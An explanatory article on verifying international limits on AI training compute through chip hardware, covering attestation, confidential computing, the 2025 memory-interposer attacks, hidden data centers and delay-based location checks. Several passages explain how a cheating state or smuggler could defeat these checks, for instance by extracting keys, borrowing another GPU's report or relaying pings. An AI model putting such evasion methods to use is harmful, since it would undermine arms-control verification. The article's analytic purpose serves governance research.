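# Hardware security for verifying how AI chips are used

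## What is being verified, and against whom

Companies train and run AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude on specialised processors, installed by the thousand in data centers. These processors interest people who want to set rules for AI because they are physical objects that an inspector can count, seal or switch off, unlike an algorithm. Hardware verification means using the processors and the equipment around them to check claims about compute (processing power and what someone does with it) without trusting whoever makes the claims. Chip engineers use "verification" differently, to mean checking a design against its specification.

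Two rival states, such as the United States and China, might agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted an agreement of this kind. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared four proposals to limit training and found caps between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP (elementary arithmetic operations). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, a thousand H100s would reach the lowest cap in about 29 days, and a hundred thousand would take more than nine months to reach the highest.

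Each government must now check that the other's data centers comply with the rules. Neither would let foreign inspectors read everything on the machines, though that would be the simplest check. The machines hold model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. They also hold customers' data and, in some buildings, military work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make a state less secure. They still expect that, after a few years of serious effort, states could verify rules on what data centers compute, but they see much less prospect of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

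No such agreement exists, and talks between Washington and Beijing are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would work out ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems. An emergency channel he had discussed with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September was not yet operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side explained how this would work.

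The most explicit request for tools is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. Its 1,324 signatories work at frontier AI companies and include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Simon Willison, 2026). They did not call for a pause. They argued that no single company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Congress is considering a narrower use. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and the Senate's defense bill includes a companion version, according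 to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

### The machines and the claims

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of AI, such as the H100 or Google's TPU. Manufacturers commonly mount eight accelerators in a server, which also has ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Operators stack servers in cabinets called racks and connect many racks into a cluster. The links inside servers and between racks make up the interconnect. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators adjust one model's weights together and must keep exchanging their adjustments, so even a large number of unconnected accelerators would be of little use. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, needs far less traffic between machines.

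*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from computer security for the parties. The prover operates the chips and makes a claim, and the verifier checks it. A prover may be a company or a government, and a verifier may be a government body or a third party such as an auditor. Harack and colleagues point out that in a treaty between rivals, each state plays both parts. Both sides then distrust the same device, because the verifier fears that the prover has tampered with it and the prover fears that the verifier or the chip's maker has hidden something inside. One deception that Harack and colleagues consider is a delivery of chips that the sender has secretly modified.

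"We will not train above the cap" is too broad for any device to check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, treat the conversion of policy goals into concrete, checkable claims as a task in itself. For hardware, the claims worth checking are mostly these:

- which chip this is: the genuine device with the serial number on the declaration, or an imitation
- where it is, to within a country or a building
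- how much it computes, in FLOP or in chip-hours
- whether it is training a model or only running one
- which model it runs, for instance the version that passed a safety test or some other

A meter reading is of little use if the verifier cannot tell which chip produced it. The verifier also learns little from a confirmed location because, as Baker and colleagues remark, locating a data center falls far short of determining how its owner uses it.

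### Three adversaries

How strong a mechanism has to be depends on who wants to defeat it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts potential cheaters into three tiers because policy writing tends to treat "tamper-proof" as a property that a chip either has or lacks.

A company cutting corners to escape a licence fee or a reporting duty works mostly in software. It may alter the firmware (the low-level software stored on a device), rearrange its workloads to disguise them, or exploit a flaw in the logic that checks licences. Ansari considers these attacks manageable with techniques that chips such as the H100 already have in some form.

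A smuggler has physical possession of the chips and needs them to work where they should not be. In November 2026 the US government issued a rule that requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for export licences for advanced chips, citing a higher-than-normal risk of diversion to China, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The same rule restricts Chinese companies' use of data centers in third countries, where an unauthorized party can use a chip remotely while it stays at its declared location, so no smuggling is needed. Well-funded smugglers belong in Ansari's middle tier, the well-resourced non-state actors. With commercially available equipment, they can work out a secret key from tiny variations in a chip's power draw, which is a side channel (an unintended path for information). They can also disturb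 the supply voltage at the right instant so that the chip skips a check.

A state that holds the chips can do all this, and its laboratories can also open a chip's package, probe the wiring, and cut and redraw circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari argues that editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, and that the graver danger is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, because it would be in every chip of the production run. The argument about scale is a judgement that is not based on a measured cost per chip. It also assumes that the secret inside one chip cannot be used to impersonate the others, so every chip needs its own key.

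Chips are hardest to secure when the suspect possesses them. Data center security normally protects the owner of the machines against outsiders, partly with walls and guards, but here the owner is the suspect and has unlimited time, no witnesses, and spare chips to ruin while practising. Existing products offer limited help. Confidential computing runs work in a protected area that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter, but Ansari notes that its designers generally don't try to defend against sophisticated physical attacks. A RAND report that Ansari cites similarly concluded that the H100's security features do not protect the chip itself against physical attack.

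Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, aims for tamper-evident hardware, which ensures that interference leaves a trace, because nobody can promise that hardware will be tamper-proof against a state. Cheating should cost companies and smugglers more than complying, and a state should expect inspectors to detect it. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals on containers of nuclear material. The seals can be cut, but a broken seal shows that someone has opened the container.

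This reasoning fits the opponent that Harack and colleagues have in mind, a party that cheats only where it expects to get away with it. Cryptographers call this a covert adversary. Such a party may stay honest if detection is likely, even if it isn't certain. US Secretary of State George Shultz made a similar argument in 1988 when he testified on the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," he said, but he judged the treaty's layers of procedures good enough.

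The lower standard, tamper evidence, requires inspections, because a trace of tampering is useful only if someone looks for it. Between inspections, the verifier may be relying on a chip whose secrets have already been extracted. The treaty's negotiators, rather than the engineers, must also decide what happens when inspectors find a broken seal.

### Fingerprints, signatures and spot checks

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, commonly 256 bits long, that anyone can compute from the file's contents with a public formula. Changing one letter of the file produces a very different fingerprint. For the formulas in current use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint or to recover a file from its fingerprint.

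The holder of a secret key can digitally sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In attestation, a device signs a statement of its identity and software. These signatures can be trusted only while the secret key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name this as the main security issue for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts a chip's key can report any location in its name.

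A commitment ties the prover to data that the verifier has not yet seen. The prover hands over a hash of the data now. If the verifier later asks for the data, the prover has to produce the original, because anything else would give a different hash. Where the data are easy to guess, the prover mixes in a random number before hashing, so that the verifier cannot find them by trying candidates. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes committing a data center to all the data that enters and leaves it. Network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, would compute the hashes, and an auditor could later demand the data behind them. A prover can commit to a false record as easily as to a correct one, so someone still has to check that the record is correct.

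Checking every record would cost too much, so the verifier takes a random sample. Suppose that a share f of the records is false and that the verifier checks k of them. Each check misses the false ones with probability 1 − f, and all k checks miss them with probability (1 − f)^k. Therefore:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the items are false, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The total number of items hardly matters once it is large, so 300 checks work as well on a million records as on a hundred thousand. But if only 0.1% of the items are false, the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. Baker and colleagues warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise using methods based on sampling.

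The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If checking exposes only half of the false records sampled, 300 checks give a 78% chance of catching at least one. The prover must also not know in advance which records the verifier will pick, or it will falsify the others. This is why the prover usually commits to all the records before the verifier draws the sample.

### Chips that nobody declared

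No mechanism on declared chips, however secure, can find undeclared ones. The verifier can only sample from the list of chips the prover declares. If the prover leaves out a whole data center, every record on the list may still be true, and three million checks will find nothing wrong.

Baker and colleagues explain that this gap affects the whole verification system because a prover who wants to avoid detection will cheat wherever detection is least likely. The system is therefore roughly as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but 10% at hidden ones, the prover would cheat at a hidden site and face a 10% chance of being caught.

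Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three sub-problems. "Preventing escape from the control regime" means ensuring that monitored facilities follow the rules. "Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition" means ensuring that new chips go only to monitored facilities. "Detecting hidden capacity" means finding chips that already exist elsewhere. Almost everything a chip can report about itself concerns preventing escape. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because small facilities are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

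Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of how many chips could be hidden on data from Epoch AI, a research institute that counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. From permits, company documents and satellite images, Epoch has located facilities that hold 15% of them, about three million. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch is one project working from public sources, and it looked only for large facilities, so a determined search could locate more than 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten think that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest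 hidden cluster. Even a tenth of that number, if each chip matched an H100, would pass a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

Satellites are good at finding big sites. An open-source classifier by Joshua Clymer recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten explain the difference by cooling equipment:

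| Facility size (in H100s) | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | large water-cooled plant or cooling towers, odd for so small a building |
| 1,000 | air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller facilities. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough that investigators could check them all. But a facility with 100 H100s draws about as much as a mid-size commercial customer, and the United States alone has millions of such customers.

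The threshold of 10,000 could be too high or too low. It rests on a single analysis that included very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may well see more than open researchers do. But an owner who deliberately hides a facility may still evade the agencies, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The risk from a hidden cluster depends on the compute cap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would have to run for almost eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. If the limit were 10²⁴, a cluster of 1,000, which satellites may miss, could exceed it in a month. Scher and colleagues, whose draft contains the lower limit, want monitoring to start at clusters of 16 H100s, which are far too small to see from orbit. Splitting a run among several sites makes it harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart warn that modest clusters of around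 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than hunt for secret data centers. The supply chain is narrow enough to make this plausible. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. If every new chip is registered at the factory and tracked afterward, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Chips made before then remain a problem until they wear out or become too outdated to matter. To track the new chips, inspectors need a way to identify each one that its holder cannot fake.

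## Chip identity and remote attestation

A serial number identifies an accelerator only if the chip's holder is honest, because anyone can print a new label. A secret key inside the chip is much harder to copy, and the chip can sign messages with the key without revealing it. Nvidia built this into the H100 because companies that rent GPUs want evidence that the machines are genuine and that the cloud provider can't read their data. Nvidia's release notes also list support for the H800 and the H20, which the company designed for the Chinese market under US export controls.

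### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a verifier wants to confirm that a server on the prover's list holds a genuine H100 with approved firmware. Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the procedure, which begins in the factory.

Nvidia gives each H100 its own public and private keys. It burns the private key into fuses, tiny links in the silicon that the factory can set only once, and keeps a record of the public key. It also signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a chip it made. An imitation, or a cheaper GPU with a false label, has no key with such a certificate and fails the check. According to Nertney, Nvidia destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. Outsiders cannot confirm this, so a government that suspects Nvidia of keeping copies would have to trust the company.

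When the chip starts, the first part to take control is its root of trust, the small part that holds the secret key. It verifies Nvidia's signature on the first firmware to run and blocks anything unsigned. Each layer of firmware then checks the next before handing over control, and hardware locks prevent changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. This procedure, called secure boot, stops a prover from loading firmware that it has rewritten to send false reports. But an old version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature, so the chip also "measures" its firmware by computing a hash of the code and storing it for the report.

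The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number at least 128 bits long, which the chip must include in its report. Without the nonce, the prover could record an accurate report, load different firmware and then replay the old report. Nvidia's checking service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects a second use for the same device.

The chip combines the measurements and the nonce in a report and signs it with an attestation key, which it generates at each full reset. It signs a certificate for the attestation key with its permanent identity key. Any change to the report on its way to the verifier invalidates the report's signature.

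Finally, the verifier checks the answer. It follows the certificates from the attestation key through the chip's identity key to Nvidia's root certificate, and checks them against a list of revoked certificates, which can exclude chips whose keys are known to have leaked. It then compares the measurements with signed reference values that Nvidia publishes for each GPU model and driver version. Outdated or unknown firmware fails this comparison unless the verifier allows that particular mismatch.

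Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, with no secret on the device. Attestation depends on a private key that must stay secret. If that key leaks, the chip may still boot correctly.

### What a valid report establishes

A valid attestation report shows that a chip with a certified key responded to the verifier's request and that it had started with firmware on the approved list. That firmware may still contain an undiscovered flaw. The report also covers only a single moment, so a verifier who wants to cover a whole year has to request reports repeatedly and decide in advance how to treat a chip that doesn't respond.

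Measuring the firmware does not show what a chip is being used for, because the same approved version can run a permitted medical model or a forbidden training job. Confidential computing can extend the measurements to the program inside the protected area, so a verifier could compare its hash with that of an approved training program. But the same training program can produce a small model or a very large one, depending on its settings and data. The verifier would also have to require specific settings and data, or approve only programs that report them accurately.

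A valid report also doesn't rule out physical tampering by the owner. The chip measures code, so fitting a circuit board between two components doesn't change the firmware's hash.

By default, Nvidia's online service checks the attestation report and returns a signed verdict. A Chinese inspector who accepted the verdict would be relying on an American company to judge American data centers. Nertney describes a local alternative for sites without a network connection, but warns that a local copy of the revocation list may be out of date. Even with local checking, Nvidia issues the certificates and decides which measurements count as correct.

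### Closed and open roots of trust

Nvidia publishes a description of its security architecture but not the complete design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study, had to piece together an account from scattered sources and experiments, with reasoned speculation where information was missing. Such incomplete information is a poor basis for a treaty in which one side distrusts the manufacturer.

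OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source alternatives. OpenTitan, which Google started with the nonprofit lowRISC, began as a design for a stand-alone security chip. Caliptra, a joint project of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a root of trust designed to be built into a larger processor. Both projects publish their hardware designs and firmware, so engineers from rival states could check the same files for weaknesses. Ansari notes that James Petrie and colleagues recommend a design of this kind for the guarantee processor, a second processor that would sit beside the AI chip and monitor its traffic.

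Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the chip in the server matches it. Someone could add a backdoor at the factory, and checking for one requires physically inspecting the silicon. Open designs therefore help most against the suspicion that the design itself contains a hidden weakness, and much less against a dishonest factory. The two sides would also have to agree on who issues the certificates.

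### Confidential computing on a GPU

Attestation lets a remote party identify the system it is dealing with. Confidential computing keeps the machine's operator from accessing the work while it runs. On the H100, this requires a protected area on the CPU too, because the program that feeds data to the GPU runs there. Nertney lists Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA as suitable technologies. Each creates a confidential virtual machine, which is a software computer that runs inside the server and has memory the operator should not be able to read.

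The virtual machine and the GPU first agree on a shared key. The virtual machine then encrypts its data and places it in memory that the GPU can access. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it internally, computes, and returns the results the same way. Both ends count the messages, so if an attacker records one and sends it again, decryption fails. The H100 also closes its debugging port and disables its performance counters, since these could reveal what a customer is running. Disabling the counters also removes a source of evidence for a verifier, who might use them to measure how much a chip computes.

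The H100 does not encrypt the data in its memory. Nertney justifies this by arguing that the memory sits in the same package as the processor, where common attack tools cannot reach it. This is reasonable if the attacker is a technician with a probe, but a state laboratory can open the package.

Accounts conflict on whether the links between H100s are encrypted. Nertney's paper, which accompanied an early release, describes encrypted transfers over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVLink traffic between H100s is unprotected and that secure communication has to go through the host computer. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Nvidia handled several H100s by assigning a whole group of GPUs to one customer and treating the links inside the group as private. This protects the customer from other customers but offers little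 protection against an operator who can access the links.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic and, according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, the GPU's memory. The operator of a Blackwell B300 server can divide it into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that the customer can check the CPU, the GPU's mode and the general health of the connections, but that attestation does not yet cover the software that manages the switches or the routing tables that determine which GPUs can communicate. This gap matters for rules on training because the number of accelerators working together limits the size of a run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest using encrypted links to verify how a cluster is connected. On the B300, the verifier could authenticate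 the GPUs but would have to trust the operator's account of the switches.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows communication much more than calculation. Nertney says that traffic between the CPU and GPU on the H100 is limited to about 4 gigabytes a second because the CPU has to encrypt it. A job that computes for a long time on little data hardly slows down.

For Blackwell, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with the protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. The authors, who work for the company Confidential.ai, found these slowdowns:

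| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference, well-configured software | about 1–3% |
| Inference, software as shipped | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Ordinary inference software slows down a lot under protection, mostly because of the way it sends instructions from the CPU to the GPU. Each instruction takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid built a test that imitates one step of text generation, with about 181 such instructions. Compared with running without protection, the step took 2.41 times as long when the instructions were sent one at a time, but only 4% longer when they were bundled into a single package.

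Bundling does not remove the slowdown in training, which comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. If the slowdown stayed the same at larger scale, protecting a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would reduce its computation by about as much as switching off 10,000 to 13,000 of them. Asad and Grunseid measured a single server and left out traffic between servers, so it is unknown whether the slowdown would stay the same. A frontier training run needs thousands of servers, and the slowdown at that scale is the figure most relevant to a treaty. Asad and Grunseid also did not test whether the protection withstands attacks.

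### The attacks of 2025

In September and October 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on this kind of protection. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between the processor and its main memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and its successor, TEE.fail. All three attacks affect Intel's SGX, which is older than TDX and protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine.

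| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | under €50 | protection of data in memory, on Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | secrecy of the key that signs SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, the newer standard | under $1,000 | secrecy of Intel's attestation keys for SGX and TDX; secrecy of keys inside AMD SEV-SNP |

Companies that rely on these protections had often argued that physical attacks need a laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a comparable setup, but they built theirs with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

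They exploited a weakness in the encryption of the server's main memory. With the same key, the same data always produce the same encrypted text, so an observer can learn to recognise values without decrypting them. Early versions of SGX used a stronger method but protected only a few hundred megabytes. Server chips must protect up to a terabyte, and the stronger method would slow them down considerably.

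Intel's attestation was especially exposed because its processors sign with a key that a protected program holds, whereas Nvidia's identity key sits in fuses on the GPU. The researchers recovered the key by observing traffic to memory, even though the processors were fully updated and Intel's own system rated them as trustworthy. With the key, the researchers could sign a false statement that any program was running under Intel's protection.

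Chuang and colleagues defeated GPU attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that Nvidia's report is not tied to the particular virtual machine that the GPU serves, so the researchers could combine a forged statement from the CPU with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. They then ran unprotected work that passed Nvidia's check, on a machine that did not need a GPU.

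A verifier can still use the borrowed report to count chips, because it comes from a chip that Nvidia made, with the listed firmware. But the report no longer supports the claim that a particular chip ran a certain program. A prover could keep some accelerators running approved software and present their reports for work done on other machines.

The attack also weakens an argument about scale. Ansari considers it implausible that a state would alter thousands of chips one by one, but he is writing about editing circuits inside a chip. The TEE.fail attack uses an interposer that fits into a memory slot. According to Goodin, the attack takes three minutes, after which the interposer need not be connected again. Ten thousand accelerators, at eight per server, fill 1,250 servers. One team could attack them all in about 63 hours, plus the time to open the servers and fit the interposer, which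 is feasible for an owner with months to prepare.

### The vendors' replies

Intel said that attacks such as Battering RAM and WireTap fall outside what its memory encryption is meant to prevent, and that it would not list them in the public register of vulnerabilities. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) kept that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope and announces no countermeasures. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk to GPUs, although TDX is one of the protections that the TEE.fail attack had broken.

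Nvidia's position is also harder to reconcile with its earlier documents. Nertney's white paper excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks but includes basic ones, and it sets the goal of preventing interposers on memory connections from leaking data or code. By 2025 a hobbyist could build such an interposer.

Excluding physical access makes sense for an ordinary cloud business, where the provider guards its buildings and customers mainly fear hackers and other customers. But many customers bought the technology so they would not have to trust the provider. Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Goodin he was surprised that "physical access is somehow out of scope when it's the entire point".

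### Repairs since then

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no software update can repair the encryption in existing processors, and they expect attacks through the memory connection to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel recommends an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM that manipulate memory addresses, but it also lists these processors as affected by TEE.fail. A full repair would require new hardware, and an Intel spokesman told Goodin that it would bring significant trade-offs in cost.

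Programmers can make the attack harder by mixing changing numbers into sensitive data so that the encrypted text stops repeating, but they would have to rearrange how each program stores its data. Intel (2026) also describes a service that checks the CPU and an Nvidia GPU in one procedure. This is more convenient for the verifier, but it does not by itself stop a prover with a stolen Intel key, who can use it to sign the CPU's part.

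Most of the practical response has been to restrict which machines are trusted. Secret Network, a blockchain service that the researchers had attacked, stopped accepting new machines and kept a list of known ones. Chuang and colleagues report that several similar services are introducing such lists, or checks that a processor is in a reputable cloud facility. Intel says owners can help by showing which processors' certificates belong to them.

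These repairs depend on keeping the machines in a trusted building. A bank can choose a cloud company with good guards, but a verifier checking a rival state's data center has no say in who operates it, so it needs physical evidence that nobody has tampered with the machines.

### From one chip to a whole data center

Onni Aarne, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes collecting that evidence together with the attestations. In a 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, he argues that designers should treat verifiability as a security property of the whole site. CPUs, GPUs and network chips can already attest to their identity and firmware. Aarne would extend attestation to the rest of the equipment and add tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access, as well as door and access controls whose records they can check.

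Remote attestation can identify a server's firmware, and a camera can record a technician opening the server, but neither can do both. To combine these two kinds of evidence, the verifier would need a register that assigns every chip's key to a server and rack, and clocks that agree closely enough to match an access record with the footage. If a technician entered at 2:10 and a server went offline at 2:14, the verifier would know which machine to inspect and which later reports to doubt.

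Aarne wants the system to preserve privacy. An operator might prove what general architecture a model has without revealing its weights, or prove that a model runs with particular safeguards against misuse. He also suggests confirming that a model reasons in human-readable text, which some researchers would like to make mandatory. He argues that commercial benefits would help motivate the work, because customers would trust such a data center more and AI companies could show regulators in real time that they meet security requirements.

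The proposal comes from a short talk and is untested. The 2025 attacks came later and make its requirements stricter. If three minutes of access are enough to steal a key, even a brief gap in the footage matters. A key stolen before the cameras were installed would still work afterward, so monitoring would have to begin when the servers are assembled, or inspectors would have to replace the exposed processors. The cameras also need protection. Ruiloba Portilla, whose study Aarne supervised, warns that sophisticated attacks can circumvent them.

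Aarne names two prerequisites. Engineers have to develop the missing protocols and physical protections, and standards bodies have to specify what a verifiable data center must prove, since laws and treaties cannot require something nobody has defined. Ruiloba Portilla has begun comparing existing security standards as groundwork for minimum requirements. Such requirements would also have to cover the chips' location, because a report sent over a network can come from a machine outside the building that the cameras cover.

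## Checking where a chip is

A verifier can check a claim about a chip's location by measuring how long the chip's attestation report takes to arrive, because no signal moves faster than light. The report otherwise looks the same whether the chip is in Malaysia or in China. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed this method for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They called it delay-based location verification, and others call it pinging. Brass and Aarne describe it as much less precise than GPS but harder to spoof. GPS signals are also too weak to get through a data center's walls, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

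### The arithmetic of a ping

The verifier sets up a landmark server, a computer whose position it knows, near the chip's declared site. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server stops the clock when the answer arrives. The signal has covered the distance twice, so:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × speed of the signal

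Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 ms after sending a request, the signal has traveled at most about 2,000 km in total, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Each additional millisecond of delay adds about 100 km to this maximum distance.

Suppose an export licence allows a chip to be in Kuala Lumpur, where there is a landmark server. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,900 km away, and the mainland is farther. A reply within 19 ms therefore rules out both. If the reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, including much of southern China, but the delay does not show that it is in China.

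Replies are often slow for innocent reasons, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign. If signing takes 5 ms, it adds 500 km to the radius. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a chip that signs faster than expected would then seem closer than it is. The calculation also assumes that signals travel at 200 km per millisecond, the speed in fiber. A radio link is about 50% faster, so if an opponent could build one, a 10 ms reply guarantees only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

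With several servers, the verifier can draw a circle around each one. If the chip is within 1,000 km of both Kuala Lumpur and Bangkok, it must be where those two circles overlap. O'Gara and colleagues describe how to estimate a single point from many measurements by adjusting a guessed position step by step until it fits all the estimated distances as well as possible. This gives a more precise location when the chip's owner is honest, but a dishonest owner could shift the best-fitting point by delaying the replies to some servers more than others.

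The circles are safer because the owner can only enlarge them, by delaying the reply. The owner cannot make the signal travel faster, and cannot prepare the answer in advance because the random number is new each time. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, since a smuggler with a chip in China could only reply late or not at all.

### When the key leaves the chip

A smuggler would gain nothing by having an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur receive the challenges and forward them to the chip in China, because the signal would still have to go to China and back. The trick works only if the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the answer itself, which requires the chip's key. Someone who has extracted the key can therefore pass the location check wherever the chip is.

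In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel consider it a realistic danger that an adversary with physical access to a chip could extract its stored key. They propose recognising a GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of by a stored key. In small-scale tests, their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, fingerprinted GPUs with a program that measures how long each processing unit takes to reach different parts of the GPU's memory. The pattern of timings hardly changed during six hours at full load, and it distinguished two GPUs without error. But the two were different products, while an inspector would have to tell one H100 from thousands of others. For telling apart GPUs of the same model, Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research.

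Combining a fingerprint with a ping is also hard. One sweep of Nvidia's B200 took about 2.5 seconds, long enough for light in fiber to cover 500,000 km, so the verifier has to time the network separately. Alpay and Alpay timed the host computer and tied the two results together with a hash. They argue that this defeats relays, since a stand-in machine would show the wrong pattern. The hash prevents anyone from altering the records later, but it does not establish that the computer that answered the ping contains the GPU that produced the fingerprint. Also, in their setting a customer runs the measuring program to check a cloud provider, whereas in a smuggling case the suspect would run it.

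### Accuracy and cost in practice

Alpay and Alpay's network measurements show how closely pings can locate a chip over ordinary internet connections. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions. For a rented B200, 169 devices responded, the nearest after 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of that device. Together, the measurements placed it within 44 km of the claimed data center and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. An older V100 was placed only within 270 km of its declared site because the nearest reliable device was farther away.

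The result of a location check depends heavily on the landmarks. In an earlier test, Alpay and Alpay measured the delay from a machine said to be in Sofia to 30 distant landmarks. The tightest limit placed the machine within 3,168 km of a landmark, and the measurements were as consistent with Reykjavik as with Sofia. In the B200 test, one landmark's registered position was wrong, which made its delay impossibly short. The measurements from the other 168 outweighed the error, but a verifier with only a few landmarks would have to confirm each one's position.

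An accuracy of 270 km is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in Hanoi or China, because Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border. A treaty that lists permitted buildings needs still finer resolution, since even at 44 km many data centers could fall within the margin of error. The verifier could put its own server inside the building, but at that range one millisecond of uncertainty about the signing time is far longer than the signal's travel time.

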